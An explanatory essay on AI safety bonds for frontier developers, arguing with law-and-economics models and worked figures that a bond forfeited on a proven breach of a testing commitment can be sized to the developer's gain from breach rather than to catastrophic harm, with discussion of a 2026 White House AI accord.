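# Sizing an AI safety bond to the gain from breach instead of the harm

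## What is a safety bond, and why can it not match the harm of a catastrophe?

A safety bond is money, or some other asset, that a company hands to a third party and loses if it breaks a stated safety commitment. It is a pledge, like bail or the performance bond a builder posts before starting work, rather than a loan that investors trade. In AI, the bonds would apply to frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies make safety promises, but keeping them can slow a company down relative to its rivals. A bond adds a financial penalty for breaking them. The hard question is how large the bond has to be, because no company could afford one that matched the damage a catastrophe would do.

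Suppose a developer promises not to release a newly trained model to the public until an outside laboratory has finished a ten-week programme of tests, for example on whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer deposits $2 billion with a trustee. If it releases the model after the laboratory completes the programme, the trustee returns the deposit with interest. If it releases the model in week six, the trustee pays the $2 billion to the public treasury, even if the model has hurt no one by then.

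The promise in this example is a *process commitment*, meaning that the developer promises to do something an outsider can check. A promise that the model will never contribute to a disaster would be a different kind of commitment, which nobody could verify until it was too late. Releasing the model in week six is the *breach*, and losing the deposit is the *forfeiture*. The *gain from breach*, written G, is how much better off the developer is if it breaks the commitment than if it keeps it, before any penalty. Here G is roughly the value of reaching the market four weeks early: extra sales, customers who would otherwise have signed with a competitor, and saved testing fees. G excludes revenue that the developer would have earned anyway after week ten.

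The designer of a bond has to decide what makes the developer forfeit it and how large it should be. The developer forfeits a *process-triggered* bond as soon as someone establishes the breach, and a *harm-triggered* bond only if harm follows. A *harm-sized* bond is as large as the damage a catastrophe would cause, while a *gain-sized* bond is just large enough to make breaking the commitment unprofitable. The $2 billion deposit above is process-triggered and not harm-sized. Whether it is large enough to keep the developer waiting until week ten depends on G.

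### The judgment-proof problem

The law usually deals with dangerous conduct through liability, which makes whoever causes damage pay for it. If the payment always equalled the damage, a company would have reason to take every precaution that cost less than the losses it prevented. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out what happens when the injurer cannot pay in full. Someone with assets of $30,000 who faces a possible liability of $100,000 will behave as if the liability were $30,000, because nobody can take more from him than he has. If the damage occurs, the victims bear the other $70,000. Lawyers call a person who owns less than he might owe *judgment-proof*.

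In symbols, let p be the probability of an accident, L the loss it causes and A the injurer's assets. Society's expected loss is p × L. The injurer's expected payment is p × A whenever A is smaller than L, so L drops out of his reckoning altogether. Shavell drew two consequences. Injurers take up activities that they ought to leave alone, and they take too little care in the activities they do take up. His illustration was an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. In his model an injurer who must pay for every accident, careful or not, takes no care at all if his assets are low enough, and takes more as his assets grow. (The problem is milder where only careless injurers have to pay.)

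Insurance does not reliably cover the shortfall, because a judgment-proof party has little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 bought full coverage of $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover $70,000 of liability that he would never have had to pay himself. A risk-averse person may reasonably decline such a policy, and in Shavell's model a risk-neutral person always does.

This problem would be much larger for catastrophes caused by AI. For scale, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cited Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He argued that no single AI company could pay for the harm in the worst cases, so each company's exposure is limited to what it can pay.

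An example with invented figures shows how much incentive the developer lacks. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the developer could lose at most $50 billion before it went under. A precaution, perhaps a longer round of testing, would cut the probability of the catastrophe by one percentage point. That would avert $10 billion in expected harm, so the precaution is worthwhile for society if it costs less than that. The developer's expected saving is one per cent of $50 billion, or $500 million, and a developer that looked only at its liability would refuse the precaution if it cost more. If the harm were $16 trillion, the precaution would still be worth only $500 million to the developer, although its value to society would rise to $160 billion.

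A deposit made in advance solves part of this problem, because the company cannot spend the money, pay it out to shareholders or lose it to other creditors before a court gives judgment. But a developer that can spare only $50 billion still cannot post $1 trillion, and a government that demanded $1 trillion before allowing a release would in effect be forbidding the release. There may be good arguments for forbidding it, but a government can do that without a bond.

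The developer also can't simply rely on an insurer or other guarantor to cover the harm. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) points out that losses from an AI catastrophe could exceed the capital of any single insurer and strain even reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers. Insurers also lack the historical damage data they normally use to set prices. A guarantor that paid would want to recover the money from the developer afterwards, and would face the same $50 billion limit.

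### Why earlier designs start from the harm

Sizing a bond to the worst case is an established idea in environmental economics. Charles Perrings proposed *environmental assurance bonds* in 1989, and again with Robert Costanza in 1990, for activities whose effects on nature nobody could yet predict with confidence. Before starting, a company would place in an interest-bearing account a sum equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage the activity might do. It would get portions back as it showed that the worst had not happened or would be less bad than feared. If damage occurred, the deposit would help pay for repair.

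This arrangement shifts the cost of uncertainty from the public to the company. The company's money stays locked up while the possible damage remains uncertain, which gives the company a reason to fund research that narrows the uncertainty. Because the bond has to pay for repairs, it must be large enough to cover them. This is workable when engineers can estimate the maximum damage and an owner can finance a bond of that size, as may be the case for a single site that needs cleaning up. For a frontier model, the largest damage anyone can seriously describe runs into the trillions, so the same rule requires a bond that no developer can post.

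Recent proposals for AI finance differ from assurance bonds in who supplies the money, but they also begin with the harm. Under the catastrophe bonds that AI Frontiers describes, investors put money into a special-purpose company and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes toward covering the losses. The article estimates a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent, so five developers each paying about $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. That is at most 0.05 per cent of a $1 trillion harm. The article expects that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which would still cover no more than 0.5 per cent.

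A catastrophe bond also differs from a safety bond in putting investors' principal at risk instead of the developer's own money. Under a catastrophe bond, the developer's incentive comes from the coupon it pays, which would rise if an independent index rated its safety practices poorly. By the article's figures, the whole coupon is about $10 million a year, and the part that varies with safety would be smaller. The article also considers triggers short of actual damage, such as a model gaining access to resources above some threshold without human direction. These triggers are meant to speed up payment by giving early evidence of a catastrophe, and they would not penalise a developer for skipping a test.

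A related design, the AI risk bond, also holds investors' principal in escrow. The developer defines an adverse event before the sale, and if that event occurs, victims receive compensation from the principal.

Friedman proposes shared residual liability: if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for it, the other developers must cover the excess. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The scheme borrows from the state associations in the United States that cover claims against insolvent insurers. It would enlarge the pool of money from one company's assets to an industry's. It would also give developers a reason to watch each other, which may be the greater benefit. But the residual payments begin only after damages exceed what one firm can pay, or pass some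 other threshold that lawmakers set in advance, so a developer that cut its tests short would owe nothing under the scheme if no catastrophe followed.

These designs have good reason to start from the harm, because victims need compensation and compensation has to bear some relation to the loss. A bond meant mainly to stop a developer from releasing an untested model in week six has a narrower aim, and does not obviously require a sum on the same scale.

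### What frontier developers have pledged so far

The most prominent joint promise that American frontier developers have made carries no bond of any size. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document at the White House, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

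- Each company should run internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment meaning, roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. The document names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the danger that models hack into systems.
- An internal team should determine whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
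- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors should receive the reports and see that the company remedies any faults.

These are loose process commitments. An outsider could in principle find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but would find it much harder to tell whether the auditor is independent. The National Law Review observes that this is because the signatories did not specify who qualifies, what methods an auditor must use or whether anyone will publish the results. They also set no penalties and assigned no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

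The accord's wording is weak in places. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a veteran of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, pointed to the phrase "we believe each company should implement". According to the veteran, a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can show that a company has violated them. The accord uses the firmer word "will" only where the companies undertake to meet regularly and establish standards. This criticism is mostly fair, but it omits a stronger sentence quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026): "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

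After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies had since agreed to deadlines. They are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date to review compliance. Deadlines make a breach easier to establish, which a bond would need, but the reported terms still include no deposit and no sum that a company would lose by missing a deadline.

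A broken promise might still have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business conduct, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, enforces it. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A company's public statement about its safety controls is arguably such a representation. If customers rely on the statement and the company does not do what it said, the FTC could call the statement deceptive even though it was voluntary. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (July 2023), a legal commentary, argued that the FTC could enforce an earlier set of White House commitments by AI companies.

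The argument is plausible, but it is uncertain how far it applies to the 2026 accord. The FTC would have trouble proving that a company misled anyone by declaring what companies "should" do. The sentence in which the signatories call themselves "committed", and the dates they accepted in December, would help its case more. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and that a White House task force is considering how existing liability law might apply to them.

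Still, an FTC case would begin after the breach, and the agency would have to prove deception, not just that a test went unfinished. A developer deciding in week six whether to release its model would be weighing an uncertain penalty of no fixed size against four weeks of revenue that it could estimate fairly well.

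## Why can a bond far smaller than the harm deter a breach?

With a bond in place, the developer in week six weighs the gain from breach, G, against the deposit it would risk by releasing early. Let B be the size of the bond and q the *detection probability*, the chance that someone finds the breach, proves it and gets the trustee to hand over the money. If newspapers report the early release but a court blocks the forfeiture, the breach counts as undetected because the developer keeps its deposit.

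Releasing early therefore costs the developer q × B on average. A developer that weighs only money, and weighs it by averages, will keep the commitment when

q × B ≥ G, or equivalently B ≥ G/q.

Suppose that q is 0.8, that a four-week head start is worth $2 billion, and that the model is not ready to sell before week six, so the developer has no more profitable breach. The bond then has to be at least $2 billion divided by 0.8, or $2.5 billion. The $2 billion deposit in the earlier example would fail, because the developer would gain $2 billion by releasing early and expect to lose only $1.6 billion. At exactly $2.5 billion, the expected loss would equal the gain, so a designer would set the bond a little higher.

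The harm, H, does not appear in this condition because nearly all of it would fall on other people. The developer gains the same $2 billion by going early whether a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $16 trillion, and the bond only has to outweigh that gain.

The condition is a simplification. A smaller bond would be enough to deter a developer that disliked risk or also feared lawsuits or losing customers. The bond would have to be larger if the developer could lose it even after keeping its word.

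Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how a government could stop its enforcers from taking bribes. In the version set out in the study notes *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), an official gains b from a bribe and the government catches him with some fixed probability. The government sets his wages over two periods to make bribery unattractive. High wages are expensive, but the government can recover the cost by charging him an entrance fee when he takes the post. The fee works as a bond because an official who loses the job also loses the well-paid years that the fee bought him.

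If an official is offered a $5,000 bribe and the government catches one corrupt official in four, he must stand to lose at least $20,000 to be deterred. This amount doesn't depend on whether the smuggler he lets through is carrying cigarettes or explosives, unless the explosives smuggler offers a larger bribe. The same calculation gives the minimum bond for a developer, with G, the gain from breach, in place of the bribe.

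### When is the commitment worth enforcing?

The harm still matters to whoever decides whether the developer should make the promise. Let p now stand for the probability that a catastrophe follows a breach, and suppose for simplicity that none can happen if the developer completes the tests. Enforcing the commitment spares society an expected harm of p × H but makes the developer give up G, so it is worthwhile only if p × H is greater than G.

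With p at 1% and H at $1 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion, five times the $2 billion gain. If p were 0.2%, the two would be equal, and at any lower p the delay would cost more than it saved. A bond of $2.5 billion would hold the developer to its promise in either case, so somebody has to judge separately whether the commitment is worth making.

That comparison is rough because G is the developer's private gain. Part of the $2 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have signed with a rival, and society loses little if they do. But people who would have used the model between weeks six and ten lose some benefit that the developer could never have charged them for. These errors partly offset each other, and only a large error would reverse a five-to-one ratio.

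The standard formula in the economics of law enforcement sets the penalty at the expected harm divided by the probability of detection, which here is $10 billion divided by 0.8, or $12.5 billion. Officials can use this formula without knowing the gain, because a developer facing that penalty would breach only if it gained more than $10 billion, and by this reckoning society would then come out ahead. But they would need to know p and H, and nobody has reliable figures for either for AI catastrophes. Sizing the bond to the gain replaces them with a commercial estimate, which is also hard to make but depends on things such as sales and market share that companies already try to forecast. Officials need a decent estimate of G to set the bond, but to justify the commitment they need only be confident that the expected harm is larger than G.

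### What if the developer pays only after a catastrophe?

A bond of $2.5 billion works only because the developer forfeits it for the breach itself. If the trustee could keep the bond only after a catastrophe, releasing early would put it at risk one time in a hundred. The bond would then have to be $200 billion to offset the $2 billion gain, even if forfeiture after a catastrophe were certain. If investigators again had only a 0.8 chance of establishing the breach and collecting the bond, it would have to be $250 billion. The lower figure is more favorable to harm-triggered bonds, and it is reasonable if a trillion-dollar disaster would attract a very thorough investigation.

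| Bond | When the developer loses it | How to calculate it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-sized | After a catastrophe | H | $1 trillion |
| Gain-sized, harm-triggered | After a catastrophe that follows a breach | G/p | $200 billion |
| Gain-sized, process-triggered | Once someone establishes the breach | G/q | $2.5 billion |

Sizing the bond to the gain instead of the harm cuts it by a factor of five, and triggering it on the breach instead of the harm cuts it by a further factor of 80. The second change has the larger effect because catastrophes are rare even after a breach, whereas a competent monitor should catch most breaches. If the catastrophe were ten times less likely but ten times worse, the expected harm would still be $10 billion and the process-triggered bond would still be $2.5 billion, but the harm-triggered bond would rise to $2 trillion.

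The reduction from $1 trillion to $200 billion follows from Proposition 1 of Shavell's 1986 paper on judgment-proof injurers, which compares strict liability with negligence. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident he causes, however careful he was. Under negligence, he pays only if he took less than due care, which Shavell set at the level that minimises the total cost of precautions and accidents.

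Suppose a warehouse owner can spend $10,000 to cut the chance of a $1 million fire from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers his chance of losing everything by five percentage points, so he will pay for it only if he owns at least $200,000. Under negligence, the precaution removes his liability altogether, so it lowers that chance by the full ten points, and he will pay for it if he owns as little as $100,000.

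Shavell's model is more general because the injurer can choose any level of care, not just one precaution. A risk-neutral injurer under strict liability then takes too little care whenever his assets fall short of the full harm. Under negligence he begins to take due care at some lower level of assets. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give an equation for that level, A′:

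x* = x̃ + p(x̃) × A′

The left side is the cost of due care. The right side is the injurer's expected cost if he falls short of it, which is the care he would still choose, x̃, plus the resulting chance of an accident multiplied by everything he owns. The two costs are equal when his assets are A′, and due care costs less when he owns more than that.

The developer in the example either waits or doesn't. Due care costs it $2 billion in lost head start, while falling short costs nothing up front and carries a 1% chance of losing its assets. The two are equal when its assets are $200 billion, the same figure as for the harm-triggered bond. (Strict liability would give that figure too, but only because the example supposes that finishing the tests removes all the risk. If some risk remained, a developer under strict liability would need more than $200 billion at stake before it would wait.)

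Care that costs money instead of effort adds a complication, which Miceli and Segerson attribute to Beard (1990). Each dollar an injurer spends on precautions is a dollar victims can no longer take from him. Precautions therefore cost him slightly less than their price, and under strict liability he may even spend more on them than he should. This matters less for a bond, because the developer has already handed the deposit to a trustee and cannot shrink it by spending more on tests.

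Under negligence law, the sum needed to deter a careless injurer is smaller than the harm, but the injurer still pays only if an accident happens. Making the bond forfeit upon a breach, even one that causes no accident, reduces the required bond from $200 billion to $2.5 billion.

### Penalties for the act and penalties for the harm

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement partly by whether the authorities prevent an act, punish the act itself, or step in only after it causes harm. His *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) gives a numerical example. Suppose an act brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If he pays only when harm occurs, he must have assets of at least 500 to be deterred. If he is certain to pay for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough.

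Shavell's example from fire safety is closer to the developer's case. A firm will install fire extinguishers costing $1,000 if it is sure to pay a slightly larger fine for not having them. The fine does not depend on how many people would die in a fire. Shavell thought this helped to explain why governments regulate theatres, nuclear plants and food producers instead of relying on lawsuits after harm occurs, since all of them can cause far more damage than their owners could pay for.

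If everyone could pay any sum, it would matter much less whether breach or harm triggered the penalty. *The Scope of Punishment* (Garoupa and Obidzinski, 2006) found that penalties for acts and penalties for harm deter equally well in a simple model with risk-neutral offenders. In the example, an 80% chance of losing $2.5 billion and a 1% chance of losing $200 billion both cost the developer $2 billion on average. *Act-Based Sanctions* (Obidzinski, 2016) lists conditions under which the equivalence fails, including limited assets, risk aversion and costly punishment. Limited assets are enough to break it here. If the developer has at most $50 billion to lose, a penalty triggered by harm gives it the same $500 million incentive to wait as ordinary liability, whatever sum the contract names.

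A harm-triggered bond in effect relies on a large penalty that is rarely imposed. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* recounts Gary Becker's 1968 argument that the least expensive way to reach a given level of deterrence is to combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. Waiting for a catastrophe saves the cost of inspecting every release, and the size of the penalty is supposed to make up for its rarity. But raising the penalty adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the offender owns. Beyond that point, only a better chance of collecting the penalty does. A process trigger improves that chance by letting the trustee act on every proven breach.

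The process trigger also removes the developer's own opinion of the danger from the calculation, because the developer loses the bond for skipping the tests whether or not it thinks the model is dangerous. Under a harm-triggered bond, the developer multiplies the penalty by its own estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If its managers put that chance at 0.01% instead of 1%, their expected loss on a $200 billion bond is $20 million, and they will release the model.

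More generally, Garoupa and Obidzinski argue that when people disagree about how likely harm is, the better trigger for a penalty depends on whether the enforcer or the average individual is better informed. Developers know their own models better than any official does, and sometimes a confident developer will be right. Forcing it to wait would then cost $2 billion and prevent no harm. But a developer with $2 billion to gain has a motive to believe that its model is safe, which is a reason not to let the penalty depend on its belief.

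Shavell explained when penalties for harm are the better choice, and two of his reasons are possible objections to process triggers. One is that officials may not know how dangerous an act is, such as leaving a live wire exposed. They then cannot set a sensible penalty for it, whereas an actual injury gives them evidence. He observed that safety regulation therefore tends to cover matters that officials can judge with fair confidence and check easily. For example, they require a hotel to have sprinklers but do not usually regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement.

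As with the sprinklers, an outsider can check whether the laboratory finished a ten-week testing programme. But it is harder to establish that finishing the programme makes a catastrophe less likely than that sprinklers put out fires. This is probably the most serious objection to a process trigger, because a bond that ensures the tests are done is useful only if the tests reduce the risk. A harm-triggered bond would avoid the problem by leaving the developer free to choose its own precautions, but the developer could not afford one.

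Shavell's other reason was administrative expense. Most dangerous behaviour never hurts anyone, and he thought courts could plausibly face a thousand times as many cases if they tried to punish all the behaviour that might lead to an ordinary accident. This is a strong argument against fining every driver who looks away from the road. It is much weaker for a handful of frontier developers, because each releases a limited number of major models a year and a monitor could look at every one.

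A process-triggered bond would still be forfeited more often per breach than a harm-triggered one. Garoupa and Obidzinski found that penalties for acts are lower than penalties for harm but fall on more people. If developers broke the commitment a hundred times, a trustee would collect about 80 process-triggered bonds and perhaps one harm-triggered bond. A large enough bond should make breaches rare, so the trustee would seldom collect from a guilty developer. But a monitor who reviews every release has more chances to accuse an innocent developer than someone who investigates only after a disaster.

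### Why the penalty should jump at a line

A graduated charge, such as a fixed sum for every day by which a developer releases its model early, would work differently from a bond. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) explains why. It defines a *price* as money people must pay to do something permitted, and a *sanction* as a penalty for doing something forbidden. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), the magazine *Regulation*'s digest of the article, says that someone who wants a bit more of a priced good pays a bit more. A sanction usually creates a jump, because anyone who steps just over the line faces the whole penalty. Cooter counted strict liability as a price and negligence as a sanction. The jump gives Shavell's injurer a reason to take due care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, since he can escape liability completely by reaching the line.

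Suppose that the developer's $2 billion gain builds up evenly over the 28 days, at about $71 million a day, and that the chance of detection is 0.8. If the developer forfeits the whole $2.5 billion for any early release, releasing one day early gains it $71 million and costs it $2 billion on average, so it would not do so. Now suppose that the trustee instead takes about $89 million for each early day, or $2.5 billion for all 28. Each early day then costs the developer about $71 million on average, the same as it gains. The developer would therefore profit from releasing early whenever a day was worth more than usual, perhaps because a rival planned to launch the next morning.

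The drawback of this jump is that once a developer has decided to release its model one day early, the bond gives it no reason not to release 28 days early, because it can lose the deposit only once. The designer therefore has to size the bond to the most profitable breach that the commitment forbids. If the developer in the example could have sold its model from the first week, skipping all ten weeks would have gained it $5 billion at the same daily rate, and the bond would have had to be $6.25 billion.

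Cooter also advised officials to use sanctions when they know what people ought to do but cannot measure the harm in each case, and to set prices when they can measure the harm but do not know the right level of behaviour. Frontier AI fits the case for a sanction fairly well. Nobody can say how much expected harm one missing day of testing causes, so nobody could set the daily charge correctly. A rule that the developer must finish the tests is easier to defend, although the right length for the programme is debatable.

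That argument would matter more than one about the exact size of the bond. In Cooter's account, moderate changes in a sanction have little effect on behaviour because most sanctions are already more than large enough to deter. Moving the line between permitted and forbidden conduct does change what people do. Raising the developer's bond from $3 billion to $5 billion would not alter its release date. Extending the tests from ten weeks to twelve would delay the release by two weeks, provided that the bond rose to at least $3.75 billion, because the head start from releasing in week six would now be worth $3 billion.

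A bond set at the minimum of $2.5 billion loses this stability, because small changes can tip the developer's decision. The bond fails if the head start turns out to be worth $2.2 billion, or if q is 0.7 instead of 0.8. A developer could also easily come to regard forfeiting a bond of that size as a price rather than a sanction. Requiring more than the minimum fixes this, and the process trigger leaves plenty of room to do so. A $10 billion bond, four times the minimum, would still be only 1% of the harm and a twentieth of what a harm-triggered bond would require.

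## How much must be added for missed breaches, wrongful forfeitures and errors about the gain?

The $2.5 billion minimum allows for breaches that go unpunished, but it assumes that a developer that keeps its commitment always gets its bond back. The testing laboratory might lose a record, or an adjudicator might misread the contract and conclude that the developer released its model too soon. Let f be the *wrongful forfeiture rate*, the chance that a developer loses its bond despite keeping its commitment.

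A developer that waits until week ten now expects to lose f × B. One that releases its model in week six gains G and expects to lose q × B. Waiting is the better choice when

(q − f) × B ≥ G, or equivalently B ≥ G/(q − f).

A breach raises the developer's chance of losing its bond from f to q, an increase of q − f. If q is 0.8, f is 0.05 and the gain from breach, G, is $2 billion, the bond has to be at least $2 billion divided by 0.75, or about $2.67 billion.

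Wrongful forfeitures therefore weaken deterrence, as missed breaches do, because both reduce what a developer can expect to save by waiting. If f equaled q, a developer would be as likely to lose its deposit by waiting as by releasing early, and no bond, however large, would make it wait.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the same condition for fines and credit the point about wrongful convictions to Png (1986). Their example is a police blood-alcohol test, which can let a drunk driver go free by reading too low or lead to a sober driver's conviction by reading too high. If a monitor examines every release, the figures above mean that one guilty developer in five escapes and one innocent developer in 20 loses its deposit.

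Although f adds little to the size of the bond, it is expensive for innocent developers. Each time a developer posted a $2.67 billion bond and kept its word, it would expect to lose 5% of the bond, or $133 million. If it made five bonded releases a year, it would have a 23% chance of wrongly losing at least one deposit. Polinsky and Shavell point out that wrongful convictions also discourage people from taking part in an activity at all, and raising the fine to restore deterrence makes this worse. Their remedy, taken from Png, is a subsidy for participating. Here the government could pay $133 million to every developer that posts a bond. The developer would receive the money whether or not it later kept the commitment, so the payment would not weaken its reason to wait.

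### Weak monitoring, delay, waivers and vague wording

The table shows how the minimum bond changes under less favourable assumptions, with the gain still at $2 billion. The last column, f × B, is the amount a developer that keeps its word should expect to lose.

| Situation | q | f | Minimum bond | Expected loss if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.8 | 0.05 | $2.67 billion | $0.13 billion |
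| Half of breaches go unpunished | 0.5 | 0.05 | $4.44 billion | $0.22 billion |
| Four-fifths of breaches go unpunished | 0.2 | 0.05 | $13.3 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Officials waive half of all forfeitures | 0.4 | 0.025 | $5.33 billion | $0.13 billion |
| Vague commitment | 0.5 | 0.2 | $6.67 billion | $1.33 billion |

The minimum bond rises ever faster as q approaches f. If q fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while f stayed at 0.05, the minimum would triple to $40 billion. A designer who expects weak monitoring would usually do better to spend money on improving it than to require a larger bond.

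Delay can also weaken a bond. Suppose a court returns the deposit to the developer during a three-year appeal, and the developer must repay it with 4% annual interest if it loses. If the developer can earn 15% a year by investing the money in its own business, losing the deposit three years from now costs only 74% as much as losing it today. The minimum bond then rises to $3.6 billion, assuming wrongful forfeitures take equally long. The developer may also have spent the money before the appeal ends. A trustee who keeps the deposit until the case ends avoids both problems, but an innocent developer then goes without its money for three years.

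Officials may also decide not to collect, perhaps because they don't want to cripple a company the government relies on or because they accept its promise to do better. If they waive half of all forfeitures, rightful and wrongful alike, both q and f halve and the minimum bond doubles to $5.33 billion. But forfeiting a larger bond does more damage to the developer, which makes a waiver more tempting. If doubling the bond raised the chance of a waiver from a half to three-quarters, the minimum would double again to $10.7 billion. A very large bond could therefore deter less than a moderate one. The designer can reduce this danger by instructing the trustee to pay automatically once the adjudicator rules, so that officials cannot intervene.

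Vague wording does more damage than the other problems because it both lowers q and raises f. The White House accord, for example, leaves open what makes an external auditor independent. If a bond backed that promise, forfeiture would depend more on how the adjudicator read "independent" than on what the developer did. A developer could hire a firm that depended on it for most of its income and have a fair chance of persuading the adjudicator that the firm was independent. Another developer might choose its auditor in good faith and lose its deposit over a small consulting contract from years earlier.

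In the table, lowering q, the chance that a breach leads to forfeiture, from 0.8 to 0.5 adds $1.8 billion to the bond. Raising f, the chance that an innocent developer forfeits, from 0.05 to 0.2 would alone add about $0.7 billion. Making both changes adds $4 billion, and an innocent developer would then lose, on average, two-thirds of what it could have gained by cheating. A promise to wait for a dated certificate from a named laboratory would avoid most of this.

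Uncertain standards can make people more careful. Polinsky and Shavell cite Craswell and Calfee (1986) on courts that observe a person's precautions with some error. Someone who takes exactly the required care may still appear to have taken too little, so he has a reason to take more. Similarly, a developer that promised ten weeks of testing might test for twelve so that nobody could accuse it of stopping early. But if it doesn't know what a promise means, it can't easily do more than the promise requires.

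### What if officials underestimate the gain?

Officials will also misjudge G, the gain from breach. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, argued that such mistakes are a strong reason to base penalties on harm instead. If an act brings someone $1,000 and the authorities set the penalty at their estimate of his gain, $950, he keeps $50 after paying it. He will therefore commit the act whether it causes $2,000 of harm or $200,000. If the penalty were based on harm, the authorities could underestimate a harm of $200,000 by 90% and still charge him $20,000, far more than he gained.

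The same thing would happen to the developer's bond. If officials estimated the gain at $1.9 billion instead of $2 billion, they would set the bond at $2.53 billion, and the developer would come out $100 million ahead on average by releasing early. If they could demand a bond sized to the harm, they could estimate a $1 trillion catastrophe at only $100 billion and still deter the breach.

In the economists' model, each person knows the gain and the harm from his act, while the authorities observe both with errors that average zero. Under a negligence rule, a person pays only if the authorities judge his gain to be smaller than the harm. The model was run for a million people, with gains and harms each spread evenly from $1 to $100. In the best result, people act only when their gain exceeds the harm, and total gains minus total harms are $16.665 million. The next table shows how much of this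 remains when people know the authorities' errors in advance.

| Largest error about the gain | Largest error about the harm | Result with gain-based liability | Result with harm-based liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $16.665 million | $16.665 million |
| $1 | $1 | $11.270 million (32% lower) | $16.658 million (under 1% lower) |
| $1 | $25 | $10.795 million (35% lower) | $15.948 million (4% lower) |

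An error of $1 does so much damage because its direction matters more than its size. For about a third of the people, the authorities underestimate the gain by a dollar, and nearly all of those people then go ahead, including those who gain $5 and do $95 of harm.

The assumption that people know the errors in advance suits a bond well. A developer can see how large its deposit is before it decides whether to breach, and it probably knows its own gain better than officials do. (When people know only how large the errors tend to be, Polinsky and Shavell still find harm-based liability superior.)

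However, their model puts no limit on what people can pay, so it leaves out the judgment-proof problem. Officials could demand everything a developer could lose, say $50 billion, which should deter the breach without any estimate of the gain. But with f at 0.05, a developer that kept its word would expect to lose $2.5 billion, more than it could gain by cheating. In their 2005 survey, the same economists treat this risk to innocent people as a reason to keep fines below the maximum when people are risk-averse.

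Their 1993 model also sets the penalty exactly at the estimated gain. Adding a single dollar to every gain-based penalty would eliminate the difference between the two rules in both simulations. Because the authorities never underestimate a gain by more than $1, the penalty would then never be smaller than the true gain. Everyone whom the authorities judged negligent would refrain, as happens in these simulations under harm-based liability. (People who would only break even do not act in the model.)

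Polinsky and Shavell accept much of this in their closing remarks, where they suggest that under a negligence rule, a penalty equal to the gain plus a margin might be better than a harm-based one. The margin would have to be large enough to deter with high probability even if the authorities have underestimated the gain. They favor smaller penalties because these cost less to impose, and cite a finding that in lawsuits over injuries other than car accidents, legal and related expenses came to nearly a dollar for every dollar that defendants paid. So the objection, though very strong against a bond set at the best estimate of G, is much weaker against one with a generous margin.

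### How large a margin?

The margin depends on how wrong officials could be about the developer's gain. Suppose they think the gain is as likely to be above $2 billion as below it, and that their estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve, describes this uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, there is about a two-in-three chance that the gain lies between $0.7 billion and $5.4 billion.

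A bond of $2.67 billion would then fail half the time. To cover 95% of cases, officials must multiply the median gain by e^1.645, or about 5.2, which gives a gain of $10.4 billion. Dividing by 0.75 to allow for missed breaches and wrongful forfeitures gives a bond of $13.8 billion.

| Chance that the bond is large enough | Gain it has to cover | Bond | Expected loss if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
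| 50% | $2.0 billion | $2.67 billion | $0.13 billion |
| 80% | $4.6 billion | $6.2 billion | $0.31 billion |
| 90% | $7.2 billion | $9.6 billion | $0.48 billion |
| 95% | $10.4 billion | $13.8 billion | $0.69 billion |
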